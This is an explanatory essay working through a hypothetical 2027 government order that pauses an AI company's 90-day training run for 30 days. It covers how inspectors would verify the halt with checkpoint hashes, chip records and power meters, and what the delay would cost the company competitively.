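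Suppose that in 2027 the government, with clear legal power, orders a company about the size of Anthropic to stop a training run for 30 days. The company is 45 days into a 90-day run at a rented 800-megawatt site. The order also forbids it to start any other run above 10²⁴ operations, and requires an inspector's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Serving customers and running smaller experiments are exempt.

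The order arrives at nine in the morning and gives 12 hours' notice, which is enough time to save the model and stop training. Anthropic took only about five hours to withdraw two models in June 2026. A longer lead time would be a mistake. The carmakers' 12 days' notice allowed them to finish their January quotas, but in AI training the unfinished product is the danger, and a company with ten days of training left could complete it in that time.

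By evening the engineers have saved the training run and stopped it. They give the inspectors a hash of the saved file, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file. The model stays with the company, so no trade secrets leave the building.

**Verification.** The landlord hands over its records of which chips the company has been using. Over the next two days, inspectors compare the records with what they find on site and fit a power meter. They see the one-second cycle disappear as the chips switch to serving customers. If inspectors relied on five-minute readings with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, they would get about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which implies about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm in a month. After an alarm, an inspector would check the company's records, which might show that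 the cause was an approved experiment. The company's other sites would need the same checks, and inspectors could not use the hash to detect a second copy of the run at one of them. To find a copy, the government would rely on the landlords and on employees willing to report it.

A saved training run is a working but unfinished model, so outside testers can spend the month finding out what it can do. Boeing, by contrast, needed special permission for each kind of test flight while the 737 MAX was grounded. But the tests would show only what the model could do after 45 days of training, and officials would want to know what it could do after 90.

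On day 30 the order lapses unless the government renews it. The company should know from the start what would justify renewal, which the NRC never settled for its reactors. If the order lapses, inspectors check the saved file against the hash and engineers reload it. That takes hours, but the company may have to wait for chips it has since promised to customers. It could instead start again with better methods its researchers found during the month, but that would probably take longer. Even if those methods cut training time by 29 per cent, the new run would need 64 days, compared with 45 to finish the saved one.

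The new model would therefore arrive about a month late. In September the top two models on Epoch AI's index of AI ability, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were two points apart. That is about one month of progress, since eight points correspond to roughly four months. A month's delay could wipe out a lead of that size, so the halted company would have good reason to ask the government to stop its rivals too.
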